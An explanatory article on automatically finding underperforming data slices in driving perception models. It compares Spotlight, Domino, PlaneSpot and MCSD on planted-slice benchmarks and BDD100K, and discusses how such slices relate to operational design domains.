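# Automatic discovery of underperforming data slices in driving perception models

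## What an error slice is, and what an operating domain needs from it

Slice discovery is the automatic search for groups of inputs on which a machine-learning model makes more mistakes than it does on average. In automated driving, the models are perception models, neural networks that detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists in camera images or LiDAR scans (laser distance measurements) and usually draw a box around each. Engineers test such a model on recordings in which people have marked every object, called the test set, and tend to summarize the results in a single score. A slice, or subgroup, is any part of the test set whose members share some property. It is an error slice if the model's error on it is clearly higher than on the whole set. Pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars at night would be a typical candidate.

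### What an average score conceals

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 pedestrians and a detector misses 600 of them, or 6%. Of the 800 who stand half hidden in the dark, it misses 240, or 30%. It misses 360 of the other 9,200, or 3.9%. The first group therefore makes up 8% of the pedestrians but 40% of the misses, which the overall rate doesn't show. The overall rate would still be 6% if a new version of the detector missed 300 pedestrians in this group and 300 elsewhere, although the group's miss rate would have risen to 37.5%. The 6% also holds only for this mix of pedestrians. In a district where half of them belonged to the weak group, the original detector would miss about 17%.

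Real detectors show gaps of this size. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. In 31.2% of cases, both detectors missed the object. The share was 5.2% within 10 metres of the car and 58.3% beyond 50 metres. An average like this can make a system look worse than it is, as well as better, because a missed car 60 metres away usually matters less than a missed pedestrian 8 metres away. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and two other Bosch engineers (2024) argue that average performance on a test set is not enough for safety-relevant uses, and that it gives near and far objects the same weight.

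Pedestrian detection has a longer record of the same problem. Researchers usually compare detectors on the "reasonable" pedestrians of the CityPersons dataset, those at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists published miss rates for ten detectors from 2018 to 2022. Two of them, APD and F2DNet, have miss rates of 8.8% and 8.7% on the reasonable pedestrians, but 46.6% and 32.6% on heavily hidden ones. These models are old and their miss rates are out of date, but a buyer who had looked only at the results for reasonable pedestrians would have seen almost no difference between them.

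In each of these cases, somebody had already decided to sort the objects by distance or visibility, and the dataset had the labels to do so. A hand-picked subset can also leave out objects that matter. Feifel and colleagues show a pedestrian standing directly in front of the vehicle whom the rules for the "reasonable" subset exclude from the evaluation. Most conditions, such as wet asphalt reflecting headlights, have no label to sort by, and slice discovery is meant for these cases.

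### The formal problem

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, state it in a form that most of the literature shares. The starting point is a fixed model f and a labelled validation set of inputs x with correct answers y. A slice-discovery method is an algorithm that takes these two things and returns several slicing functions g, each of which gives 1 for a member of its slice and 0 for everything else. With ℓ as the error on a single item, every slice has to satisfy

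E[ ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x, y) = 1 ] > E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] + ε

The average error inside the slice must exceed the average error on all the data by more than a margin ε. Yu and colleagues add that the slice should be as coherent as possible. In the invented example, ℓ is 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for a detected one. The average error is 0.30 in the group of 800 and 0.06 overall, so the group qualifies for any margin below 0.24.

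The data must be held out from training. Large networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few mistakes left there carry little information about mistakes on the road.

The choice of margin varies between papers, and so does the comparison group. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential method for images, compared a slice with the data outside it instead of with the whole set, and used a margin of 10 percentage points of accuracy to build its test cases. For a small slice, the two comparisons give nearly the same gap (in the example, 26 points to the remaining data and 24 to the whole set). For a slice that covers half the data, the gap to the whole set is only half the gap to the remaining data, so a large weak region can qualify when compared with the remaining data but not when compared with the whole set.

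The inequality also sets no minimum size, so a small group can satisfy it by chance. If the detector's true miss rate on a group of 20 pedestrians is the ordinary 6%, it still has about a 3% chance of missing four or more of them, an apparent miss rate of at least 20%. An algorithm that searches 500 such groups will therefore find around 14 that satisfy the inequality with a margin of 10 points. Practical methods add a size limit or a statistical test, or check the slice on fresh data.

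### Why high error is not enough

A single group of all 600 missed pedestrians trivially satisfies the inequality. Its miss rate is 100%, which no other group can exceed, but it doesn't explain why the pedestrians were missed. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* to justify a second requirement. Membership in the group is also known only after a pedestrian has been missed, so nobody can use it to predict which future pedestrians the model is likely to miss or to decide which new images to collect.

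The second requirement is coherence. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) call a slice coherent if its members share a single concept that people can understand. The naive baseline in their experiment was a small random sample of misclassified images, which has a high error rate by construction but most likely no common theme.

That definition depends on a human judge, but an algorithm needs a number. Most methods get one from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network computes from an input so that similar inputs get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores a slice by the average cosine similarity between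 its members and their centre, and by how consistently those members lead to the same wrong answer. Yu and colleagues link every item to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space and count the links that stay inside the slice. Both methods measure closeness as a network computes it, so they may find a tight cluster that a person would have no name for.

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has done much to connect clusters with names. OpenAI trained it on pictures and their captions to embed both pictures and text in one space, so a photograph of a person in the rain lies near the phrase "a person in the rain". One can therefore find a phrase for a group of pictures, or sort pictures by a phrase, without further training. Gannamaneni and colleagues report that CLIP recognised properties such as age and gender very well in portrait photographs but less well on pedestrians in street scenes,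 where poses are awkward, the light is poor and other objects block the view. Detectors also have trouble with these pedestrians, so the labels are least reliable for the cases that matter most when searching for weak groups.

### From whole images to single objects

Much of this work began with image classification, where a model gives one answer per image and the answer is right or wrong. A driving image may contain twenty pedestrians, and the detector can find some, miss others (false negatives) and report a few that are not there (false positives).

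Calling an image wrong if it contains any error lets a classification method run unchanged, but it penalizes images with many objects. If a detector has a 6% chance of missing each pedestrian, independent of the others, an image with one pedestrian contains a miss 6% of the time and an image with twenty contains at least one miss 71% of the time. Crowded streets would then come out as a severe error slice even if the detector handled each person in a crowd as well as a person alone. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore build slices from objects instead of images. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows several kinds of item in a slice: a correctly detected object, the true object behind a false negative, the image region behind a false positive, a region where the predicted and true outlines disagree, or the whole image when the failure is global. It calls this kind of work instance-level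 because it concerns single objects.

A detection is usually counted as correct based on its intersection over union (IoU) with a true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A common rule accepts a match above 0.5. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The IoU is 3,000/5,000, or 0.6, so the pedestrian counts as found. If the predicted box is 15 pixels off, the IoU drops to 0.45, and this small misplacement counts as two errors, a false negative for the pedestrian and a false positive for the box. With boxes 100 pixels wide, the same 15-pixel shift leaves an IoU of 0.74. Narrow and distant objects are therefore more easily counted as missed, and a slice of "missed distant pedestrians" may partly consist of pedestrians that were detected with slightly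 misplaced boxes.

Detectors also attach a confidence to every box, and the number of misses depends on the confidence threshold below which one discards boxes. Average precision (AP), the standard detection score, removes that dependence. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) describes how to compute it. At a given threshold, recall is the share of true objects the detector found, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Varying the threshold traces a precision-recall curve, and AP is the area under it. Averaging AP over object classes gives mean average precision (mAP).

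The inequality above needs an error for every item, but AP, despite its name, is not an average over objects. It depends on how the detector ranks its boxes. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives an example in which an extra false positive leaves AP unchanged because it ranks below the last correct box. One can still compute AP separately on each slice, as Yu and colleagues do for their driving data, but comparisons between slices are less reliable because precision depends on how many objects each slice contains. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the pedestrians and produces 100 false positives in each of two sets. Its precision is 90% on a set with 1,000 pedestrians and 47% on a set with 100. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a "normalised precision" that replaces the actual number of true objects with a fixed number, so that night recordings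 don't score worse just because they contain few pedestrians.

A false positive, such as a phantom pedestrian, has no true height, age or degree of occlusion, so a rule about those properties cannot cover it. Methods that slice by properties of labelled objects are therefore, in practice, methods for finding false negatives. Feifel and colleagues consider false negatives the higher priority, and they may be right, but a vehicle that brakes for phantoms is also a hazard.

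### How much a person has to name beforehand

Papers in this field often advertise that they need no predefined labels, and the phrase covers quite different amounts of prior naming.

Clustering methods such as Domino look for regions of the embedding space where errors are frequent. A person or a second model then has to describe what the examples in each cluster have in common. This can reveal weaknesses that nobody anticipated, but a cluster may have no clear meaning, or several.

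In rule search, engineers fix a vocabulary of properties and values, and an algorithm searches for the combinations on which the model performs worst. Gannamaneni and colleagues choose pedestrian properties such as age, clothing colour and degree of occlusion, and use CLIP to assign each pedestrian's values. A weak combination might be men who are more than 90% hidden. Six properties with four values each give 24 single conditions, 240 pairs and 1,280 triples, too many to check by hand. Each result has a readable name, but the search can't find weaknesses that depend on properties outside the vocabulary.

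In the hypothesis-testing method of Zhang and colleagues, a language model lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night" or "bicycle lying on the ground", drawing on general knowledge and descriptions of the images. A second model that handles both images and text then scores how well each object fits each condition, and the method keeps a condition only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. A person can also propose conditions. One expert who tried the tool *VISLIX* (2025) noticed snow in some images and used a text query to check whether snow hurt the detection of cars. Weaknesses that neither the model nor a person proposes go untested.

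### What an operating domain is made of

An automated driving system only has to work within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions its makers designed it for. Abrecht and colleagues quote the definition in the standard SAE J3016, which covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. An online vocabulary of transport terms gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and with good lane markings. An exclusion is a condition that the makers remove from the ODD, so the system must not drive in it.

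Regulators are beginning to require such descriptions. According to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft global technical regulation requires manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. A separate draft UN Regulation on the approval of automated driving systems went out to governments on 30 July 2026. It is considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months (United Nations, 2026).

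All of these descriptions refer to a place, a time or a kind of traffic. Abrecht and colleagues point out that an ODD can only be a coarse, high-level description of the world, whereas a perception model receives pixels or laser points. Error slices come from the level of these inputs. For driving, the central question is therefore whether a slice found in test data describes a condition that a vehicle can avoid.

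Some error slices translate directly into limits on the operating domain. Johnson and colleagues imagine a company whose detector misses stop signs in snow. Once someone has described the weakness and checked the description, the company can delay the launch in regions where it snows. The 800 half-hidden pedestrians in the dark are a harder case. The formal definition allows slicing functions to use the correct answer y, which a moving vehicle does not have, and Cao and colleagues note that attributes of single objects become available only after detection. A car cannot avoid a pedestrian it has failed to detect, but it can stay off the road at night. If 2,000 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the example were recorded at night, including the 800, and the detector did as well on the other 1,200 as it does by day, then excluding night would remove about 287 of the 600 misses. It would also rule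 out all the night driving that involved only the other 1,200, where the detector worked normally.

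## Clustering errors in embedding space: Spotlight and Domino

The estimate of what a ban on night driving would achieve started from a group of pedestrians that had already been described. Spotlight (2021) and Domino (2022) established the basic approach to finding such groups without a prior description. Both were developed and tested on classifiers, not driving detectors, and newer methods have since surpassed them, but most of the newer work still borrows from their designs or compares against them.

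### Spotlight

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, take the embedding from the tested model's own final hidden layer, the last thing it computes before its answer, so Spotlight needs no second network. Besides the embedding zᵢ of each input, it needs only the loss ℓᵢ, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

The method places a centre μ in the embedding space and gives every input a weight that falls with distance from it:

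kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖zᵢ − μ‖², 0)

An input at the centre has weight 1, and one further away than 1/√τ has weight 0, so τ controls the width of the region. An optimiser then adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible, while the total weight stays above a minimum size S:

maximise Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ, subject to Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S

Without the minimum total weight, the best region would always shrink to the single input with the highest loss. For example, four inputs might lie on a line at distances 0, 1, 1.5 and 3 from the centre, with losses of 2.0, 1.5, 0.4 and 3.0. If τ is 0.25, the region extends to distance 2, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.44 and 0, and the weighted loss is 1.51. A tiny region around the fourth input would have a weighted loss of 3.0, but its total weight would be only 1, so a minimum of 2 rules it out.

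The search begins with a region wide enough to hold the whole dataset. d'Eon and colleagues replace the hard minimum with a penalty for falling below a target weight, and gradually lower the target until it is 5% above S. To find another slice, they multiply each loss by 1 − kᵢ/max(k), which reduces the losses of inputs already covered, and repeat the search. In the example, the losses become 0, 0.38, 0.23 and 3.0, and the next region moves towards the fourth input.

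The user has to choose S. d'Eon and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 10% of the data and settled on 2% for images, because the smallest regions had no common theme and the largest were too broad. In a test set of 10,000 pedestrians, 2% is a total weight of 200, a quarter of the 800 half-hidden pedestrians in the dark from the earlier example. Spotlight would probably return only part of that group, and the size of that part would depend more on S than on the extent of the weakness.

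On FairFace, a set of face photographs, Spotlight found five regions of high loss for a classifier of perceived gender: faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. Spotlight had no access to the dataset's age and race labels, but those labels confirmed the demographic skew of the regions. The images with the highest individual losses had less in common with one another. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the regions were broad categories, such as tools or dogs, within which the model confused one class with another.

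Spotlight's results were weaker on chest X-rays. Two regions had a recognisable theme (a letter R at the edge of the scan, and very high contrast), but d'Eon and colleagues could see both almost as easily in the highest-loss scans, and they were not convinced that Spotlight had helped. They did confirm that it finds high-loss regions on FairFace and ImageNet, where its first region had a higher average loss than any of 50 ordinary clusters. Their evidence that the images within a region share a theme is mostly their own judgement from looking at them.

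Using the tested model's own embedding also has a drawback. If a network has learned to recognise water birds by the water behind them, its final layer mostly encodes backgrounds, and a region in that space can't separate one kind of bird from another. d'Eon and colleagues warn that a biased representation may hide an important weakness in this way, and that a search that finds no weaknesses doesn't prove the model has none.

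### Domino

Domino (Eyuboglu et al.) instead embeds the inputs with a separate network, groups them, and then looks for a phrase that describes each group.

Domino embeds photographs with CLIP, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the model being tested. CLIP is a poor fit for chest X-rays and EEG recordings, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own embeddings on X-rays and EEGs paired with physicians' reports. Running Domino on LiDAR scans would require comparable pairs of scans and text.

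The grouping uses a mixture model, which assumes that every input belongs to one of several hidden clusters and estimates what each cluster looks like. In Domino each cluster j has a normal distribution of embeddings z, a distribution of true labels y and a distribution of predictions ŷ. The model treats these three as independent within a cluster. Fitting it means maximising the log-likelihood

L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

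The outer sum runs over the inputs and the inner one over the clusters. P(j) is the share of the data in cluster j. The algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating how likely each input is to belong to each cluster and re-estimating the clusters from those probabilities.

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embeddings. With a small γ, the clusters hold similar-looking inputs, whether or not the model gets them wrong. Raising γ groups more of the errors together, but those errors may have little in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 and advise users to lower it if the slices look incoherent and raise it if the model does well on them.

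Without a large γ, such as 10, the embedding would easily outweigh the error when Domino assigns image crops to clusters. Suppose a classifier wrongly answers "no pedestrian" for 10% of the crops in cluster A and 60% of those in cluster B. That answer is six times as likely under B, and a γ of 10 raises this ratio to the tenth power, or about 60 million. But Domino compresses long embeddings to 128 numbers, and if each of those fits cluster A just 1.15 times better than cluster B, the combined ratio is also about 60 million, in favor of A.

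Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those where the distribution of predictions differs most from the distribution of true labels. The difference is large if 80% of the crops in a cluster show a pedestrian but the classifier predicts one in only 30%. If the classifier misses a pedestrian in 20% of the crops and raises a false alarm in another 20%, the difference is zero, even though 40% of the predictions are wrong. Domino makes clusters that mix both kinds of error less likely by initializing each cluster with a single type of outcome, such as misses or false alarms.

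To describe a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose CLIP embedding has the highest dot product with the difference. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) gives the example of a car classifier that performs poorly on vintage vehicles. Subtracting the average car should leave whatever makes these cars unusual, so "vintage" should rank above "car". For ImageNet, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia. Domino always returns its best match, so a cluster with no common theme still gets a description.

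*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot soon afterwards. PlaneSpot goes back to the tested model's own embedding but first compresses it to two dimensions. It then adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third dimension, fits a mixture model, and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

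### dcbench and its planted slices

Inspecting example images, as d'Eon and colleagues did, can't settle which method is better. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore trained classifiers with known weaknesses and measured how often a method recovered them. They created the underperforming slices in three ways.

- A rare slice is a subclass that makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data, so the model sees few examples of it.
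- A correlation slice comes from a training set in which two properties occur together more often than they should, with a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8. Of 10,000 faces, half with the target property and half with the other, a correlation of 0.8 leaves 4,500 with both, 4,500 with neither and 500 with each one alone. The model can learn to rely on the wrong property, and then does badly on the 1,000 mismatched faces.
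- For a noisy-label slice, they give a subclass wrong labels with a probability between 1% and 30%.

A "setting" is a combination of a dataset, a trained model and one or more planted slices. The benchmark collection dcbench includes public settings. According to dcbench's *Tasks* documentation page, a problem includes the trained model, its predicted probabilities, its final-layer activations, CLIP embeddings and the true slice labels of the test images.

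The score is precision at 10. The method learns slices on a validation set, then assigns test images to them. For each slice, precision at 10 is the fraction of the ten images with the strongest membership that belong to the planted slice. Only the best match counts, so a method that returns three slices whose top tens contain one, zero and seven such images scores 0.7.

This is lenient in two ways. A method is not penalized for the other slices it returns, even if they are meaningless, and ten images give little evidence of whether it found all of the planted slice or only a small part of it. Plumb and colleagues describe a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returned only the misclassified 10% would suggest that the model always fails on such photographs. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) reports that Johnson and colleagues found that models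 often perform normally on the complete group from which a discovered slice is drawn.

Eyuboglu and colleagues report that Domino identified 36% of the planted slices in 1,235 settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the planted slice's name or a synonym in 35% of rare-slice, 41% of correlation and 39% of noisy-label settings. This is a good result given that the phrases came from a list of thousands, but the top phrase was something else in most settings.

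In experiments that held the embedding fixed, Domino's mixture model reached a mean precision at 10 of 0.64 on rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, about double the next-best method. On correlation slices, it did worse than a baseline that only sorts the inputs by true label and prediction, because most of those errors are mismatches between two properties and the sorting already groups them.

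With the same grouping method, CLIP embeddings beat the tested model's own activations by nearly 15 points on trained models, which is evidence against Spotlight's use of those activations. BiT, an image network trained without text, did just as well as CLIP on these models, so the advantage may come from a better general image network and not from language. However, only an embedding shared with text can supply the descriptions. On correlation slices, CLIP's lead over the activations was much smaller, probably because a model that relies on the wrong property also encodes it.

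Yu and colleagues, whose own method later scored higher than Domino on all three kinds of slice, count 886 public settings in dcbench instead of 1,235. The larger number includes medical data:

| Planted slice | Photographs | Chest X-rays | EEG | Total in the Domino paper | Public in dcbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 177 | 15 | 10 | 202 | 118 |
| Correlation | 520 | 176 | 10 | 706 | 520 |
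| Noisy label | 287 | 30 | 10 | 327 | 248 |
| All | 984 | 221 | 30 | 1,235 | 886 |

The 886 public settings all use photographs. Of the 349 missing settings, 251 are medical and may be missing because of patient privacy. The other 98 are rare or noisy-label settings on photographs, and neither paper explains why they are missing. Scores on the public settings are therefore not directly comparable with Domino's 36%. Yu and colleagues also noticed that many public settings contain several planted slices, and that the model performs better than its own average on some of these slices. They scored only the worst slice in each setting.

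### What later methods changed

Domino's users have to choose the number of clusters, and its description step has no access to what the tested model computed. *CB-SLICE* (2026) addresses both problems with a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a set of named concepts and then bases its answer on them. Its explanations refer to concepts that the network uses, and it has a criterion for how many slices to return. However, it requires training this extra network, which needs a suitable list of concepts. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) changes the embedding so that inputs lie close together if the same training examples shaped the model's answers to them. The method of Yu and colleagues includes coherence in its objective and, like Spotlight, works from losses.

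### Why driving is harder

Domino's likelihood needs both a predicted class and a true label for every input, but a missed pedestrian has no prediction and a falsely detected pedestrian has no true label. PlaneSpot has the same difficulty because it needs the model's confidence in the correct class. For this reason, Yu and colleagues left both methods out of their experiment on driving images and compared their own method only with Spotlight.

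One could apply Domino by treating every labelled pedestrian as an input and "found" or "missed" as the prediction. But the true label would be the same for every input and carry no information, phantom detections would be left out, and the result would depend on the confidence and overlap thresholds that define a miss. Spotlight doesn't need classes because it works with any loss. It still needs one embedding per input, and a detector has no obvious embedding for a pedestrian it missed. d'Eon and colleagues faced a similar problem with a model that answers questions about a text and computes one embedding per word. They used the embedding of a special marker and found little structure in the resulting slices beyond broad topics.

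Planted slices are also simpler than the failures of a driving detector. Each has a single known cause and a sharp boundary, whereas darkness, distance and occlusion come in degrees and combine. Plumb and colleagues tested how much such complications matter. They generated images of simple shapes, mislabelled the training images in one to three chosen groups, and trained classifiers to detect whether a square was present. The classifiers were almost always wrong on these groups and about 99% accurate elsewhere, so all their weaknesses were known. They repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes, using groups such as "elephants with people".

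Their measure is stricter than precision at 10. A group counts as discovered only if the slices with at least 80% of their images inside it together cover at least 80% of the group. For the photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Groups discovered, simple shapes | Groups discovered, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |

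All three did worse on photographs, despite the easier threshold. Plumb and colleagues caution that these models probably have natural weaknesses too, which can lead a method away from the planted ones, and that weaknesses created by mislabelling may differ from natural ones. In both experiments, the methods found a smaller share of the groups when a model had more of them, and mostly struggled with more narrowly defined groups. A detector in traffic will have many weaknesses, and "pedestrian half hidden at night" is a narrow one. On the simple shapes, many of the failures came from merging several groups into one slice. If a method merged pedestrians in the dark with cyclists in heavy rain, the slice's average error would still be high, but an engineer would have trouble naming the condition to avoid.

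## Searching for compact error groups in BDD100K driving images

MCSD (Manifold Compactness based error Slice Discovery) measures how coherent a finished slice is and searches for slices that score well on this measure. Spotlight and Domino do not measure coherence. Yu and colleagues presented MCSD at AAAI 2026 and tested it on a driving detector as well as on classifiers.

### Counting neighbours inside a slice

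MCSD embeds every image with CLIP, which gives 512 numbers per image, and links each image to its ten nearest neighbours. Let qᵢⱼ be 1 if image j is among the ten nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice S is the number of links that start and end inside it, divided by the number of its members:

MC(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ, with i and j both in S

This score is the average number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that belong to the same slice, so it can't exceed 10. A slice made up of a random 1% of the data would score about 0.1.

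"Manifold" refers to the assumption that real images fill only a thin, curved part of the embedding space. A straight line between two distant images may leave that part, but a chain of near neighbours stays inside it. To test whether counting links works better than measuring spread, Yu and colleagues compared nested groups of face photographs. Blond men are a narrower group than blond people, so a good measure should rate them as more coherent. The variance of the embeddings should therefore have fallen, but it rose from 36.2 for blond people to 39.6 for blond men. Compactness correctly increased each time the group was narrowed.

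### The optimisation problem

MCSD gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem whose objective contains products of two variables:

maximise Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

The first term adds up the losses ℓᵢ of the chosen images, and the second counts the links among them. λ sets how much each link counts relative to a unit of loss, and α is the largest fraction of the n images that the slice can contain. The slice consists of the αn images with the largest weights.

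A case with six images can be worked by hand. Suppose they lie on a line, A at 0, B at 1, C at 3, D at 4.5, E at 5.5 and F at 5.9, and each has links to its two nearest neighbours. A links to B and C, B to A and C, and C to B and D, while D, E and F link only to one another. Their losses, from A to F, are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. With α at 0.5, the slice holds three images. Three of the possible slices matter:

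| Slice | Sum of losses | Links inside | Objective, λ = 0 | Objective, λ = 0.5 | Objective, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 2.4 | 2 | **2.4** | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| A, B, C | 2.1 | 5 | 2.1 | **4.6** | 12.1 |
| D, E, F | 1.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 4.2 | **13.2** |

Without the link term, MCSD would pick the three images with the highest losses, even though one of them, D, lies far from the other two. With λ between 0.1 and 0.9, it picks the neighbours A, B and C. Above 0.9, it picks D, E and F, which are not an error slice because their average loss of 0.4 is below the overall average of 0.55.

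Yu and colleagues guard against this when they choose λ. They run the search on one half of the validation data with seven values from 0.5 to 3, and check each resulting slice on the other half. They keep the λ that gives the most compact slice there, provided the model's performance on it is at least 15 percentage points below the overall level for a classifier's accuracy, or 10 points for a detector's AP. Among slices that meet this threshold, lower performance is not an advantage. For a classifier of blond hair with 76.4% accuracy on blond people, the slice at λ = 0.8 had an accuracy of 18.1% and a compactness of 3.71. At λ = 2, which they used for their reported result, accuracy was 33.8% and compactness 8.09.

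The user also sets the slice size in advance. Losses and links are never negative, so adding an image never lowers the objective, and the search always fills the slice up to the cap. Based on experience, Yu and colleagues set α to 5% for validation sets below 5,000 items and 1% for larger ones. On the blond-hair classifier, increasing α from 1% to 30% raised the slice's accuracy from 19.2% to 67.7%. The severity of a weakness found by MCSD therefore depends heavily on the slice size the user chose, as it does on the minimum size in Spotlight.

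Each image has a fixed number of links, so every link that doesn't end inside the slice must leave it. Rewarding internal links is therefore the same as penalising outgoing ones, and the search favours groups that are separated from the surrounding images. In the example, A, B and C have six links, five to each other and one from C to D.

To find another slice, the user removes the first one and runs the search again. A run is slower than the alternatives but still practical. It took 171 seconds on 16,811 face images, compared with 93 for Spotlight and 26 for Domino.

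### Results on planted slices

MCSD returns a list of validation images, not a rule. To find the corresponding test images, Yu and colleagues train a small neural network to recognise the listed images from their embeddings and then take the test images with the highest scores. On the 886 public settings of dcbench, this gave the following precision at 10, with compactness in brackets:

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
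|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% (6.22) | 61.1% (7.81) | 60.6% (8.71) |
| Domino | 36.2% (4.14) | 52.5% (4.06) | 51.7% (5.53) |
| Spotlight | 32.3% (4.78) | 28.7% (2.67) | 43.2% (4.20) |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% (2.93) | 18.1% (1.59) | 29.4% (3.30) |

MCSD leads Domino by about 9 to 11 points. This is the best evidence for the method, because the search never uses the labels of the planted slices. But scoring only the ten strongest members somewhat overstates its performance. Its average precision over the whole ranking of test images, a stricter score, was 40.3% on correlation slices, 52.4% on rare slices and 38.4% on noisy-label slices. MCSD still came first, but much of a planted slice evidently ranked lower.

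PlaneSpot ranks last in all three columns, although it recovered the most groups in Plumb and colleagues' experiments. The methods' ranking seems to depend a good deal on how the weaknesses were planted and what counts as finding them.

Yu and colleagues also use the table to argue that compactness can replace the planted labels, since it ranks the methods in mostly the same order as precision. The exception is the correlation column, where Spotlight's slices are more compact than Domino's but match the planted ones less well. Four methods are a small sample for this claim, and one of them maximises compactness.

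Yu and colleagues also tested whether the slices help to repair a model. On face images, MCSD's slice for the blond category consisted of men, so the researchers added blond men from the validation data to the training data. For the other category, they added the slice's own images. The classifier's accuracy on its worst group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, compared with 42.4% after adding the same number of random images. The gain on chest X-rays was similar. They did not run this experiment on driving images.

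### The driving experiment

BDD100K is a collection of 100,000 dashcam videos from the United States, with one labelled frame from each. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) published it in *BDD100K*, with boxes around ten kinds of object. The MCSD experiment, by a different group, uses 79,863 of the frames, split 2:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, so the last two have almost 20,000 images each. The detector is YOLOv7, a fast model from 2022, and the search was run separately for pedestrians and traffic lights, which have many examples and a fairly high overall AP. MCSD is compared only with Spotlight.

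| Test images | Pedestrian AP | Pedestrian compactness | Traffic-light AP | Traffic-light compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.4% | – | 69.2% | – |
| MCSD slice | 53.8% | 6.60 | 57.3% | 4.78 |
| Spotlight slice | 57.3% | 2.05 | 46.3% | 2.61 |

Both methods found images on which the detector does much worse than it does overall. For pedestrians, MCSD found the worse slice, with an AP 17.6 points below the overall AP, compared with 14.1 points below for Spotlight's. For traffic lights, Spotlight found the worse slice, at 22.9 points below the overall AP. MCSD's was 11.9 points below, slightly more than the 10-point threshold used to choose λ.

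MCSD's groups are clearly more compact, but MCSD maximises compactness, first in the search and again in the choice of λ. The test images are new, so the result does show that the groups carry over to unseen data, but not that people would find them easier to understand. Spotlight's pedestrian slice is also more compact than a random one. On average, two of the ten nearest neighbours of an image in the slice also belong to it, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 expected by chance, depending on α.

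The evidence that people can recognise a theme in the slices is a set of sample images. Yu and colleagues show 18 randomly drawn images per slice in their appendix and a few in the main text. They describe the images from MCSD's slices as all taken at night, for both pedestrians and traffic lights, and see hardly any common pattern in the images with the highest losses. About 40% of BDD100K was recorded at night, so 18 images drawn at random from the whole dataset would all be night scenes only about once in 15 million tries. The slices are therefore mostly night images, but they may include some daytime ones, since a slice with 15% daytime images would still yield 18 night scenes about one time in twenty.

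Whole-image embeddings probably make night an easy theme to find. If Yu and colleagues passed complete frames to CLIP, as their description suggests, a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall in a frame 720 pixels high would shrink to about 12 by 31 pixels. The version of CLIP they used reads images in patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the pedestrian would cover less than half of one patch. Darkness changes every patch, so the nearest neighbours of a night scene will tend to be other night scenes, whatever the pedestrians are doing. Whether a pedestrian is half hidden behind a parked car would affect the graph much less.

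### Whether night was a discovery

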